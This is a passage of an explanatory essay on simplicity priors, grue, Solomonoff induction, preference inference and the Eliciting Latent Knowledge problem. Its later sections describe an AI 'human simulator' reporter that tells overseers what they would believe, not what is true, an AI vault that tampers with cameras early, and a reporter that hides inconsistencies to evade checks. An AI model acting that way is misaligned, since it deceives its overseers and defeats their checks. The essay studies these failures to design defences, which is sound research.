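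Swinburne could accept all of this, since a principle we know a priori doesn't need support from observation. Other realists might say there is only one rational prior, or one family of priors that agree in the long run. Belot objects with a result about predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. A method counts as learning a sequence if it is right at least two-thirds of the time in the long run. For every method, there is another that learns all the same sequences and some others. If rationality required everyone to agree in the long run, it would sometimes forbid methods we know to be better.

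A more cautious realist could believe only the answers of methods that are sure to reach the truth. Estimating a coin's bias by the proportion of heads is such a method, so after enough tosses this realist might believe that the bias is exactly ½. But no method is sure to discover whether the bias is a rational number, so the realist would be in the strange position of having to believe that the bias is ½ while declining to believe that it is rational.

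Belot concludes that realists have been complacent about underdetermination, not that realism is false. He also describes how scientists deal with underdetermination in practice. It is a theorem that X-ray images of a head taken from any finite number of directions are consistent with any given region inside it being empty. Medical scanners work anyway because the method used to reconstruct the image excludes large changes in density over very short distances. This is a preference for smooth solutions, like preferring a line to a wiggly polynomial, but doctors can justify it by what they know about human tissue.

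GRACE, a pair of satellites, measured the Earth's gravity every month from about 500 kilometers up. The measurements alone couldn't show where mass had moved inside the Earth. Geophysicists assumed that most monthly changes came from water and ice near the surface, which let them estimate how fast glaciers were melting. Over southern Hudson Bay, extra water explained only a small part of the increase in gravity, and geophysicists had separate evidence that the crust there is still rising after the last ice sheet melted.

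Belot thinks this remedy fails for science as a whole, because no outside knowledge is left to bring in. It could still work for the vault, where a simplicity penalty would be like the scanner's bias toward smooth pictures. The engineers would need independent evidence that honest translation is the shorter solution for their predictor before relying on the penalty in scenes they can't check.

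## Green and grue: how simplicity depends on the language used

Whether honest translation is the shorter solution also depends on the language we write the solutions in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this kind of dependence in 1955 with an invented color word. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say January 1, 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. A stone doesn't have to change color to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweler examined last year is grue, and so is a blue one that nobody sees until 2041.

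Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they make different predictions about the emeralds that miners will first dig up in 2041. Like the two reporters, the two hypotheses are empirically equivalent only on the observations made so far.

The grue hypothesis seems more complicated because we have to mention a date to explain it in English. Goodman replied by imagining people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before 2040 and green otherwise. To explain "green" to these people, we would have to say that it means grue for things examined before 2040 and bleen for everything else. In their language, green is the color with a date in its definition, so "all emeralds are grue" seems simpler than "all emeralds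 are green".

People had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. Norton (2004) says in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the new element was the symmetry between the two vocabularies. Exchanging the color words turns one vocabulary's definitions into the other's, so any argument for green has a counterpart for grue. It then seems that no method of inference could justify preferring green.

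Norton replies that the symmetry rarely holds once we consider other facts. For example, emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb other colors of light, and those atoms absorb the same light no matter when someone first looks at the stone. To restore the symmetry, we would have to rewrite chemistry, optics and eventually all of science in grue-like terms. Norton thinks the two versions of science would then most likely describe the same facts in different words. If they did differ, nobody could say how, so we shouldn't expect any method to choose between them.

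### The shortest program

Computer scientists have tried to make simplicity less dependent on language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at what we now call *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols. The program runs on a universal machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other.

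Solomonoff also turned the idea into a prior. Suppose we feed a universal machine *U* a program made of random coin tosses. The probability that its output begins with the string *x* is

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that produce *x*, each cut off as soon as *x* has appeared, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. A string gets more weight if it has a short program or if it has many programs. This is the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. To predict the next bit, we compare the weights of the two strings that add a 0 or a 1 to what we have seen.

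Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how the grue problem arises again when simplicity is measured by program length. Suppose we have seen ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter. If the counter adds 10 bits and we ignore all other programs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a zero. But another universal machine, which Neth calls "gruesome", could have a single built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones" and need a longer program to print only zeros. Its prior could favor a one just as strongly.

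The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*. Any program for machine *A* will run on machine *B* if we put an interpreter in front of it, a program that makes *B* imitate *A*. The interpreter has a fixed length, so for any hypothesis *h*,

$$|K_A(h) - K_B(h)| \le c,$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program for *h* and *c* depends on the two machines but not on *h*. Suppose that *c* is 500 bits. The theorem then allows both of these languages:

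| Language | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Odds if each bit halves the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 bits | 1,000 bits | 10<sup>60</sup> to 1 for the simulator |
| B | 900 bits | 1,100 bits | 10<sup>60</sup> to 1 for the honest reporter |

Changing the language shortens the honest reporter by 300 bits and lengthens the simulator by 100, both well within the constant of 500 bits. The gap between two hypotheses can change by up to twice the constant, because one can get longer while the other gets shorter. A lead is therefore certain to survive this change of language only if it exceeds 1,000 bits. Even a one-kilobyte interpreter, which is tiny by programmers' standards, has 8,000 bits, and a constant that large raises the threshold to 16,000 bits.

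The constant matters less for long records of data. For a string whose shortest program has a million bits, 500 bits is a difference of 0.05%, and as we collect more data, the difference in complexity per symbol between the two machines approaches zero. But the two reporters don't get longer as we collect more data, so the constant matters as much as it did at the start. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for a single string, the difference between two machines can be "literally anything", since we can always choose a stranger machine.

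Engineers could choose a language in which the honest reporter is a one-bit command, but only if they already had a translation from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which is what they hoped training would find.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns any computable pattern, whichever universal machine we choose. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives the result in terms of the weight *W* that the prior assigns to the process really producing the data:

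$$\text{total expected error} \le -\log_2 W.$$

The total error is the predictor's extra surprise, in bits, compared with someone who knew the true probabilities, summed over every prediction it will ever make. If the data follow a fixed rule with a weight of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, the total error is at most 1,000 bits. Each time the predictor gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, the total grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is. If a different language makes the rule 500 bits longer, the limit rises to 1,500.

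A predictor with a prior that favors grue would therefore recover from its mistake about emeralds. It would expect blue emeralds in 2040, see green ones, and perhaps move on to a version of grue with a later date, but it could make this kind of mistake only a limited number of times. Before 2040, however, the theorem gives us no reason to expect green. Neth likewise objects that convergence in the long run doesn't determine what we should predict after any finite number of emeralds.

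The theorem also applies only if someone examines the later emeralds. It limits the errors in predicting the observed sequence, so it doesn't cover claims about things nobody ever observes. In the vault, the sequence might consist of camera videos and the answers that people can check. A universal predictor would learn to forecast both, but since the two reporters agree on every checked answer, the choice of language would still determine the odds between them.

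### What does the work in Solomonoff's theorem

Some writers use the theorem to defend Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictors give more weight to shorter descriptions and reliably converge on the true probabilities, so favoring short descriptions seems reliable. Sterkenburg (2016) finds the flaw in this argument using a result by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. These three proved that Solomonoff's predictors for the various universal machines are exactly the predictors we get by giving some weight to every hypothesis of the kind Solomonoff allows, as long as a program can approximate the weights.

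Suppose we swap the weights that one of these predictors gives to a 1,000-bit hypothesis and a 1,200-bit one. The new predictor prefers the longer hypothesis, but it still converges because it leaves out no computable pattern. It is also Solomonoff's predictor for some other machine. Any Bayesian method converges on the truth, with the same bound on its total error, if the truth is among its hypotheses. Sterkenburg concludes that the important assumption is that a computable process produces the data, and that simplicity adds nothing to the argument.

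Solomonoff long thought the dependence on a machine was a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective choice of machine. Later he treated the choice as subjective prior information that nobody could avoid.

A further problem is that no program can compute the universal prior. Defenders answer that we can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. When critics bring up gruesome machines, defenders answer that the different priors converge. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

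Neth's argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a program can compute, Putnam builds a sequence by choosing at each step the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program can produce this sequence, but the predictor never does better on it than guessing, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. A different computable predictor may give the same sequence a positive probability. For example, after a million zeros, a predictor that always gives each bit a 50% chance will still give another zero 50%, while one that was certain of zeros from the start will still give it 100%.

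We could accept only approximations that agree in the long run, but they would all have to exclude some of the same computable patterns in advance. The universal prior was supposed to exclude none. Someone could also claim to hold the uncomputable prior and use approximations only as calculating tools. Neth doubts that a person or an AI system could hold a prior that no physical process can represent.

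Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that any computable learning method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of machine, so advice to approximate the universal prior gives engineers very little guidance. They would do better to learn what bias their own method has and where it suits the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* takes a step in this direction with its finding that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg considers this a possibly significant finding about one kind of simplicity, but only a starting point for explaining why networks generalize well. For the vault, we would need to know whether honest reporters are simple in that sense, which we can't determine from their length in English or Python.

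### Natural words and measurable quantities

In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis proposed measuring the simplicity of theories only in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, those that make things genuinely alike, such as mass and charge in physics. In that language "green" would need a long definition, and "grue" would need a longer one. Defenders of structural realism answered Newman's objection with a similar restriction, and Lewis's proposal has the same weakness, because we need some way of knowing which properties are natural before we can use them to judge theories.

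Lewis's language might suit the question about the diamond. Described in terms of particles, a diamond is a regular arrangement of carbon atoms, while a viewer's opinion about it involves a brain. "The labels report where the diamond is" would therefore probably be much shorter than "the labels report what viewers conclude". This advantage would shrink for questions about whether anyone in the building is frightened or has given consent, because the honest answers also involve brains. Engineers would still have to make training favor what is short in the language of physics, although the network stores nothing in that language.

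A more recent proposal, Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (2025), relies on measurement instead. It begins with an extreme version of grue. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by inventing a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the theory's assumptions hold. Scorzato objects that nobody can measure Ξ directly with the precision that the original theory allows for its own quantities. He therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically equivalent version that keeps the same things measurable with the same precision.

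For this to exclude grue, he needs a rule that a single direct measurement must give one connected range of values. A thermometer can read 20 degrees, give or take one, but it can't read "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone first examines a green emerald within a second of midnight on January 1, 2040, and their clock may be off by a second. They know the stone is green, but it is grue if they looked just before midnight and bleen if they looked just after, so in the grue vocabulary the result splits into two separate possibilities. If they treat grue as directly measurable anyway, they lose precision. The problem is worse years later, when nobody can tell whether a green emerald in a drawer is grue or bleen without a record of when someone first examined it. An accurate theory therefore has to define grue in terms of color and time, and this definition makes the theory longer.

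In a later version of the paper, Scorzato applies this to a German joke that the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and that everyone who says they have lived there is lying. We could shorten this theory by inventing a word for people who have never claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and saying that those people rarely lie. But to use the word throughout science without losing accuracy, we would have to ask about Bielefeld in every survey on every subject.

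Scorzato wants to describe how scientists choose theories, and he explicitly doesn't try to show that the theories they choose are more likely to be true. His proposal explains fairly well why grue seems artificial, but it is less useful for the vault, because "what the viewers say" is not artificial in this way. We can measure it directly by asking the viewers, who answer "yes" or "no". The diamond's location is harder to measure, and in the worst scenes people can't measure it at all. A rule that favors measurable quantities might even help the human simulator.

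### Measuring length in the predictor's concepts

For a reporter attached to a predictor, the most relevant language is probably the predictor's own. The reporter can use whatever the predictor has already worked out, so only what the reporter adds should count toward its length, as in Hubinger's conditional bit count. Using the predictor's language also makes the measure of simplicity less arbitrary, because the predictor's concepts are a fact about a particular network and not something we choose.

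Suppose the predictor has about a million concepts, each with its own number. Picking one out takes 20 bits. If one concept is the location of the diamond, the honest reporter needs about 20 bits, plus a little more to put the answer into words. If the predictor has no concept of what viewers will say, the simulator has to work this out from the video, which might take another 1,000 bits. The honest reporter is then much simpler than the simulator. This could happen with a predictor that learned from vaults where people rarely appear and nothing on camera depends on their opinions.

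But a predictor that forecasts scenes with people probably models what those people believe, as assumed in the pointer argument. If the predictor has a concept for what a viewer of the video would say, the simulator also needs only about 20 bits, and the two reporters are equally long.

How often an AI uses a concept can affect which reporter is simpler. An efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that are used more often. A concept that accounts for one use in 8 gets a 3-bit name, while one that accounts for one use in 1,024 gets a 10-bit name. The vault's AI learns to predict how people will judge each video, so it may well use their verdict more often than the diamond's location. If the verdict had the 3-bit name and the location the 10-bit name, the simulator would be 7 bits shorter and the odds would be 128 to 1 in its favor.

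For yes-or-no questions, the truth and people's conclusions are related in the same way as green and grue. We can define people's conclusion as the truth when they are right about a scene and its opposite when they are wrong, but we can also define the truth from people's conclusion in the same way, so these definitions don't make the truth more basic. The condition "people are right about this scene" plays the part of the date in Goodman's definition of grue. If a predictor stored people's conclusions and a record of their mistakes, an honest reporter would have all the information it needs, but it would have to combine two concepts, while a simulator of people's conclusions would use only one.

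As with emeralds, other facts can break the symmetry. A stolen diamond may turn up on another camera even if nobody noticed the theft, so it is useful for the predictor to represent the diamond directly. That makes the honest reporter short, but the simulator may be short too, since the predictor may also represent the viewers directly.

The predictor's language also depends partly on our choices. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network, so "its own concepts" has no definite meaning until we limit how a reporter may read the predictor. Suppose a reporter may use only weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in one layer. If the network stores both the diamond's location and the viewers' verdict in a form that such sums can read, each reporter needs 4,096 weights. A penalty on the number of weights would not favor either one, and a single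 predictable labeling mistake, worth about 20 bits, would then make the odds a million to one in favor of the simulator.

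## Human choices explained by different goals: when the simplest account is wrong

A similar problem arises when we try to work out what people want, because we see their choices but not their goals. Computer scientists call this inference *inverse reinforcement learning*, and economists have a parallel method for estimating preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

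Inferring people's goals from their choices would be easier if they always did what was best for those goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would conclude that the student underestimated the work. But a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later could have acted the same way.

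Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavior can settle which goals explain a person's choices, and argued that simplicity can't settle it either.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, represents the person's goals by giving a score to each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns those goals into behavior, and it includes all the person's skills and biases. The person's *policy*, π, lists what they would do in every possible situation. A planner and a goal fit the person if

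$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any goal passes this test. Suppose we say that someone's only goal is to be as cold as possible. If we pair this goal with a planner that ignores goals and always produces π, the pair fits everything the person does, including putting on a coat. The same pairing works for any goal, which proves the first theorem. Since π covers every situation, the rival accounts agree on all possible behavior, whereas the two reporters agree only on the training data.

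Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these splits degenerate. In one, the person is a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what they do, so *R* gives 1 to the action in π and 0 to every other action. Armstrong pointed out in a talk that, on this account, every decision we have made is the best we could have made. In another, the person has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. In a third, the person has no goal and follows a fixed habit.

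### One hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards they share are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only one, the other two tens, would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Suppose she calls, Bob turns over the two tens, and she loses.

She probably wanted to win and trusted the odds. But she might have wanted to flatter Bob by losing to him, and called because his confidence convinced her that he had the tens. Here are five accounts of her choice, with the advice each would suggest if she played the hand again and a helper could see Bob's cards.

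| Alice's goal | How she chooses | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Sensibly, judging by the cards | Tell her to fold |
| To let Bob win | Sensibly, judging by Bob's confidence | Tell her to call |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
| To avoid the choices she makes | As badly as possible | Make her fold |
| None | By fixed habit | Anything, since no outcome matters to her |

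All five accounts predict that she calls. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would help us choose between them. If she folded when she was sure to lose, we would conclude that she wanted money. But this assumes that she acts sensibly once she knows the cards. Someone who wanted to lose and always did the worst thing for that goal would fold too.

The choice of account matters because an AI might act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, if any goal is possible, whatever the AI does will fall short on some goal by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

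### Assuming that people choose well

Economists usually avoid part of this problem by assuming a planner. In a standard model, people weigh the consequences correctly, but random variation in their tastes means they are only more likely, not certain, to choose the better options. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to its value.

Even then, behavior doesn't determine the goal. Suppose that a commuter takes the train on 80% of days and drives on the rest. Rawat and Rust note that we can always use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. The model then reproduces the commuter's choices exactly, because

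$$\frac{e^{\log 0.8}}{e^{\log 0.8} + e^{\log 0.2}} = 0.8.$$

This reward only records what the commuter did. If the train started running late, a commuter who cared about being on time would drive more often. The recorded reward gives no reason to avoid being late, so it still predicts that the commuter will take the train on 80% of days. Experiments can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if we observe someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, we can determine their rewards up to a constant.

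That proof relies on knowing the planner. If we don't know it, we can explain the commuter's response to late trains by changing the planner instead of the goal. Shah and colleagues considered requiring the planner to work in the same way across similar tasks, but even then, the same behavior could come from a person pursuing a goal well or pursuing its opposite badly.

We can also assume the goal and infer something else. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted to win. The researchers could then estimate what servers believed about their chances when serving in different directions. That assumption seems safe in professional tennis, but it would have been wrong about Alice if she wanted to flatter Bob.

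### How simple the wrong accounts are

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Suppose that the shortest split that fits a person takes 10,000 bits. We can add an instruction to run its planner on its goal, which produces the person's behavior, and another to present this behavior as a fixed habit with no goal. If these instructions take 50 bits, the habit account needs at most 10,050. In general,

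$$K(\text{habit, no goal}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every split that fits, where *c* is the length of the added instructions. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate splits. It assumes a "reasonable" language, by which Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that can express these instructions briefly.

They also show that any goal is about as simple as its opposite. If a planner *p* with goal *R* fits the behavior, we can reverse the goal and have the planner reverse it again before using it. The two descriptions differ by only a few bits, and which is shorter depends on the language, since a program that looks for the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

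The theorem doesn't show that the true account is longer than the degenerate ones. If the true account were the shortest and the habit account were 50 bits longer, a simplicity prior would strongly favor the true account. The case against simplicity therefore also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest.

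Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person's goals has to contain information that the person's behavior doesn't. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to specify how much of each price is bias and how much is a liking for chocolate. People's judgments about this vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behavior without finding one.

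These are reasons to think that a reasonable account is complicated, but they don't show that a shorter program could produce the same behavior. A more informative account doesn't always take more bits. A program that computes the digits of pi can be far shorter than a list of the first million, even though it also determines all the later digits. If a person's brain worked by applying a planner to a goal, the shortest program for their behavior might contain both. The habit account would then have to contain them too, and would be slightly longer.

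Armstrong and Mindermann consider other penalties. Penalizing running time doesn't exclude the habit account, because it runs as fast as the behavior itself. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate splits, but someone could still meet that requirement by using a fixed habit for half of all situations and the goal of doing exactly what one does for the other half.

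One could do the same in physics by putting the whole history of the universe into the laws and leaving the initial conditions empty. Physicists don't worry much about this, perhaps because they mostly want predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post, makes a similar comparison. If two theories of gravity always predict the same things, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use, but two accounts of Alice that predict the same choices can require opposite advice.

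### Whether people have a planner and a goal

Choosing the simplest account can't reveal the true split between people's goals and their errors if no such split exists. Christiano doubts that people are rational agents with noise added, because human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes produced by evolution. He thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the split is badly defined than to find it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

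Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine that keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a separate switch, and then keeps pressing button 1. Each further press of the switch makes it change buttons again. The machine may want to press button 0 and be overridden by the switch, it may want to press button 1 and be freed by the switch, or the switch may change what it wants. Its goal is unclear even though we know its complete program, so the uncertainty doesn't come from missing data.

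This objection weakens the claim that simplicity picks the wrong account of people, since there may be no right one. But it doesn't help someone building an AI to assist people. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the AI imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs a way to tell which of their choices were mistakes.

### Examples and assumptions that break the tie

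A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a few obvious facts would exclude the absurd accounts. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, probably doesn't have the opposite of ordinary goals. Armstrong agrees that such facts exclude many accounts, but thinks that many others would remain, some simpler than the right one. By the time we had added enough facts to exclude those too, we would have written the person's goals by hand.

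The reader's facts depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want. Their theorem also applies to human observers, yet people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions with simulated people in a small grid world. One version assumed that people were close to optimal. The other gave the learning system the person's goals on some tasks, so that it could learn the person's biases and use them to infer goals on other tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that it reduced performance by much more than this improved it.

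Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, had more success by training a network on labeled examples to infer goals directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. In one test, a simulated robot arm gestured toward the place where an object should go but never picked the object up, and the network inferred the goal from these gestures. A robot trained on the inferred goals closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true goals, while robots trained to imitate the gestures made no progress. The method also worked when the arm always reached for the wrong place, as long as its errors followed a pattern that revealed the right place.

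Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data their method approaches the best inference possible from the behavior. The proof requires new behavior to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Someone also has to know the true goals behind the training examples, which is easy in a simulation but harder with people.

Without such labels, a small mistake in modeling human error can have serious consequences. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that in some tasks, even a tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors about that person's goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity or wrong models of behavior, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

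### From goals to reporters

A human simulator resembles the habit account of Alice. It reproduces what people say without using the predictor's information about the diamond, just as the habit account reproduces what Alice does without identifying what she wants. In both cases, the account of people's behavior may be shorter than the rival account of what underlies it.

The habit account can be only slightly longer than an account that gives Alice a goal, because every account of Alice produces all of her behavior, and a short instruction can extract that behavior and discard the goal. This limit doesn't apply to human simulators. An honest reporter doesn't contain what people would conclude from a faked video, so no short instruction turns it into a human simulator. The honest reporter can therefore be much shorter than the simulator, as it was in the vault with a single layer of abstraction.

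Labels are also less useful in the vault. Schwarzer and colleagues knew the true goal from their simulation even when the arm reached for the wrong place, so their network could learn how behavior differed from goals. The vault's owners have correct labels only for scenes that people understand, where people's conclusions match the facts.

The owners have one advantage, since they can inspect the predictor. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Both programs make the same choice in this hand, but a reader can tell them apart if the variable names mean what they seem to mean. Nobody can yet read a brain this way. The owners can read every number in a predictor, but the numbers aren't labelled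 with what they represent.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) discusses how behavior also leaves an AI's beliefs partly undetermined, which makes inspection more important. But it may be easier to find what an AI represents as true than what it wants. We can't tell from the program of Armstrong's button machine which button the machine prefers. However, the program has to record whether the outsider has pressed the switch an odd or an even number of times, and anyone who understands the program can find that record. An AI's information about the diamond's location is more like this record than like a preference.

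## The SmartVault again: penalties other than length

The predictor may contain a record of where the diamond is, but a length penalty may not make a reporter use it if the dictionary is longer than a model of the viewers. A prior can also penalize features other than length. Christiano and colleagues looked for some that would count against the human simulator, and tried four.

### Computation time

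A human simulator has to work out what a viewer would believe, while an honest reporter can reuse the predictor's reasoning. Penalizing slow reporters should therefore favor honesty.

Penalizing computation time seems to fail for the same reason as penalizing length. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, answering almost any question honestly may require reading a great many of them. A larger predictor slows down the honest reporter without slowing down a reporter that imitates human reasoning.

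However, imitating human reasoning doesn't take a fixed amount of work. Inferring what caused the events in a video can be extremely hard, so a simulator can only give the best answer it finds in the time available. Suppose any of a thousand sequences of events could have opened a door in the vault. The simulator may have to examine them all, while the honest reporter reads off the one the predictor already inferred. A larger predictor has done more of this work, so the honest reporter's advantage can grow along with the computation it needs.

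The training questions might be too easy for this to matter. If a simulator can get them all right with a fixed amount of work, the honest reporter will still be slower once the predictor is large enough. Harder questions help only if the predictor can solve them. Neither reporter could read an encrypted message on a screen in the vault, for example. Engineers would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Reading the predictor would also have to save more time than any shortcut for imitating the viewers. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions meets these conditions, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

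### Variables the predictor computes late

The forecast video is the last thing the predictor computes. A reporter that needs the video to answer a question about the diamond is suspicious, because the predictor must have computed the diamond's location before it could produce the video. Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could avoid most of the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing everything else itself.

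Suppose the predictor simulates a scene one minute at a time. In minute 2, a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond. In minute 9, the screen rips, revealing the theft. The honest reporter can answer "no" once the predictor has simulated minute 2, but the human simulator has to wait for minute 9 to find out that people will notice.

Now suppose that a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond.

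| Minute | Event | What the predictor can tell by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robber makes the camera show a flawless false picture | People will believe the diamond is safe |
| 5 | The robber takes the diamond or gives up | Whether the diamond is safe |
| 10 | The video ends | What every frame shows |

An honest reporter needs the first five minutes, and a simulator that waits for the whole video needs all ten. But another reporter could stop as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In this scene it would answer "yes" after minute 1. People's beliefs are correct in the training scenes, so this shortcut causes no errors there, and training will favor it if it ever saves time. If early tampering is the only kind that fools the reporter, the vault's search for plans may then select ones in which the vault itself tampers with the camera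 early.

### Reporters that fit many predictors

An honest reporter's dictionary depends on the details of one predictor. Its entry for the diamond might be "check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal", which would produce gibberish with a predictor in which those variables meant something else. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that stores videos in the same way. Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

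We use a logarithm because it measures how many bits of the predictor the reporter already specifies. In the earlier invented example with six layers of abstraction, the honest reporter is 12,000 bits long and the simulator 10,500. Suppose that the honest reporter's dictionary would work with only one predictor in 2<sup>5,000</sup>, and the simulator with one in 2<sup>500</sup>. Describing the reporter first then saves 5,000 bits on the predictor for the honest reporter and 500 for the simulator. Subtracting these savings from the reporters' lengths gives totals of 7,000 and 10,000, which favors the honest reporter. This is the same kind of saving as in Christiano's two-stage proposal, but it comes from describing the whole predictor and not just the people in it.

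A human simulator can also be made to depend on one predictor. It could contain a copy of the predictor's description, randomly spot-check the predictor against it before each answer, and give nonsense if the check fails. It would then work only with that predictor, which gives the largest possible saving, and the check takes very little time. But the copy adds length, and if engineers penalize length at the same rate, the extra bits cancel the extra saving.

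But no reporter can save more bits than the predictor has. A predictor that simulates atoms might use a few simple laws that take only 1,000 bits to state, yet track so many atoms that the dictionary is long. The honest reporter's total is then at least 11,000 bits, while the simulator's is 10,500. A realistic predictor would also have to describe how the atoms start out, including the ones that make up people, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the proposal, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

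### Answers that don't fit together

A human simulator treats each scene separately. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, it will report tampering in that one and not the other. Someone who compared the answers might become suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues consider a subtler case, a break-in where the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera's data. The predictor correctly assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering, while people still expect 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the predictor's forecasts for these plans. A human simulator has to explain each forecast where the diamond looks safe as a person would, and a person would consider tampering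 and a successful defense equally likely.

| For plans with the memory trick | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tampered with | 49% | About 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | About 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |
| Both, according to the answers | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |

The simulator almost never reports both tampering and safety, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Engineers could penalize this pattern.

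A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would have to compute which way people's expectations were wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on many other scenes, a slow process. But a model only twice as large as the human one might be enough to find the same errors, and the predictor could be a trillion times as large as the human model. Cheating would then take much less computation than honest translation.

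Comparing scenes at random makes cheating harder. It is like questioning two suspects who can't confer, where one suspect's false story has to hold up whatever the other is asked. Complexity theorists have shown that a questioner can verify a much broader class of claims with two such suspects than with one. Honest answers might therefore be the easiest way to stay consistent. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas in practice people also seem to need a preference for simple theories. The researchers call this argument far from watertight and think some consistency check might well give honesty a large advantage.

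### Ideas from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal won a prize if it handled every counterexample the center had already published. The center then looked for a new counterexample to each winning idea, and in several cases it found one only by making a further pessimistic assumption.

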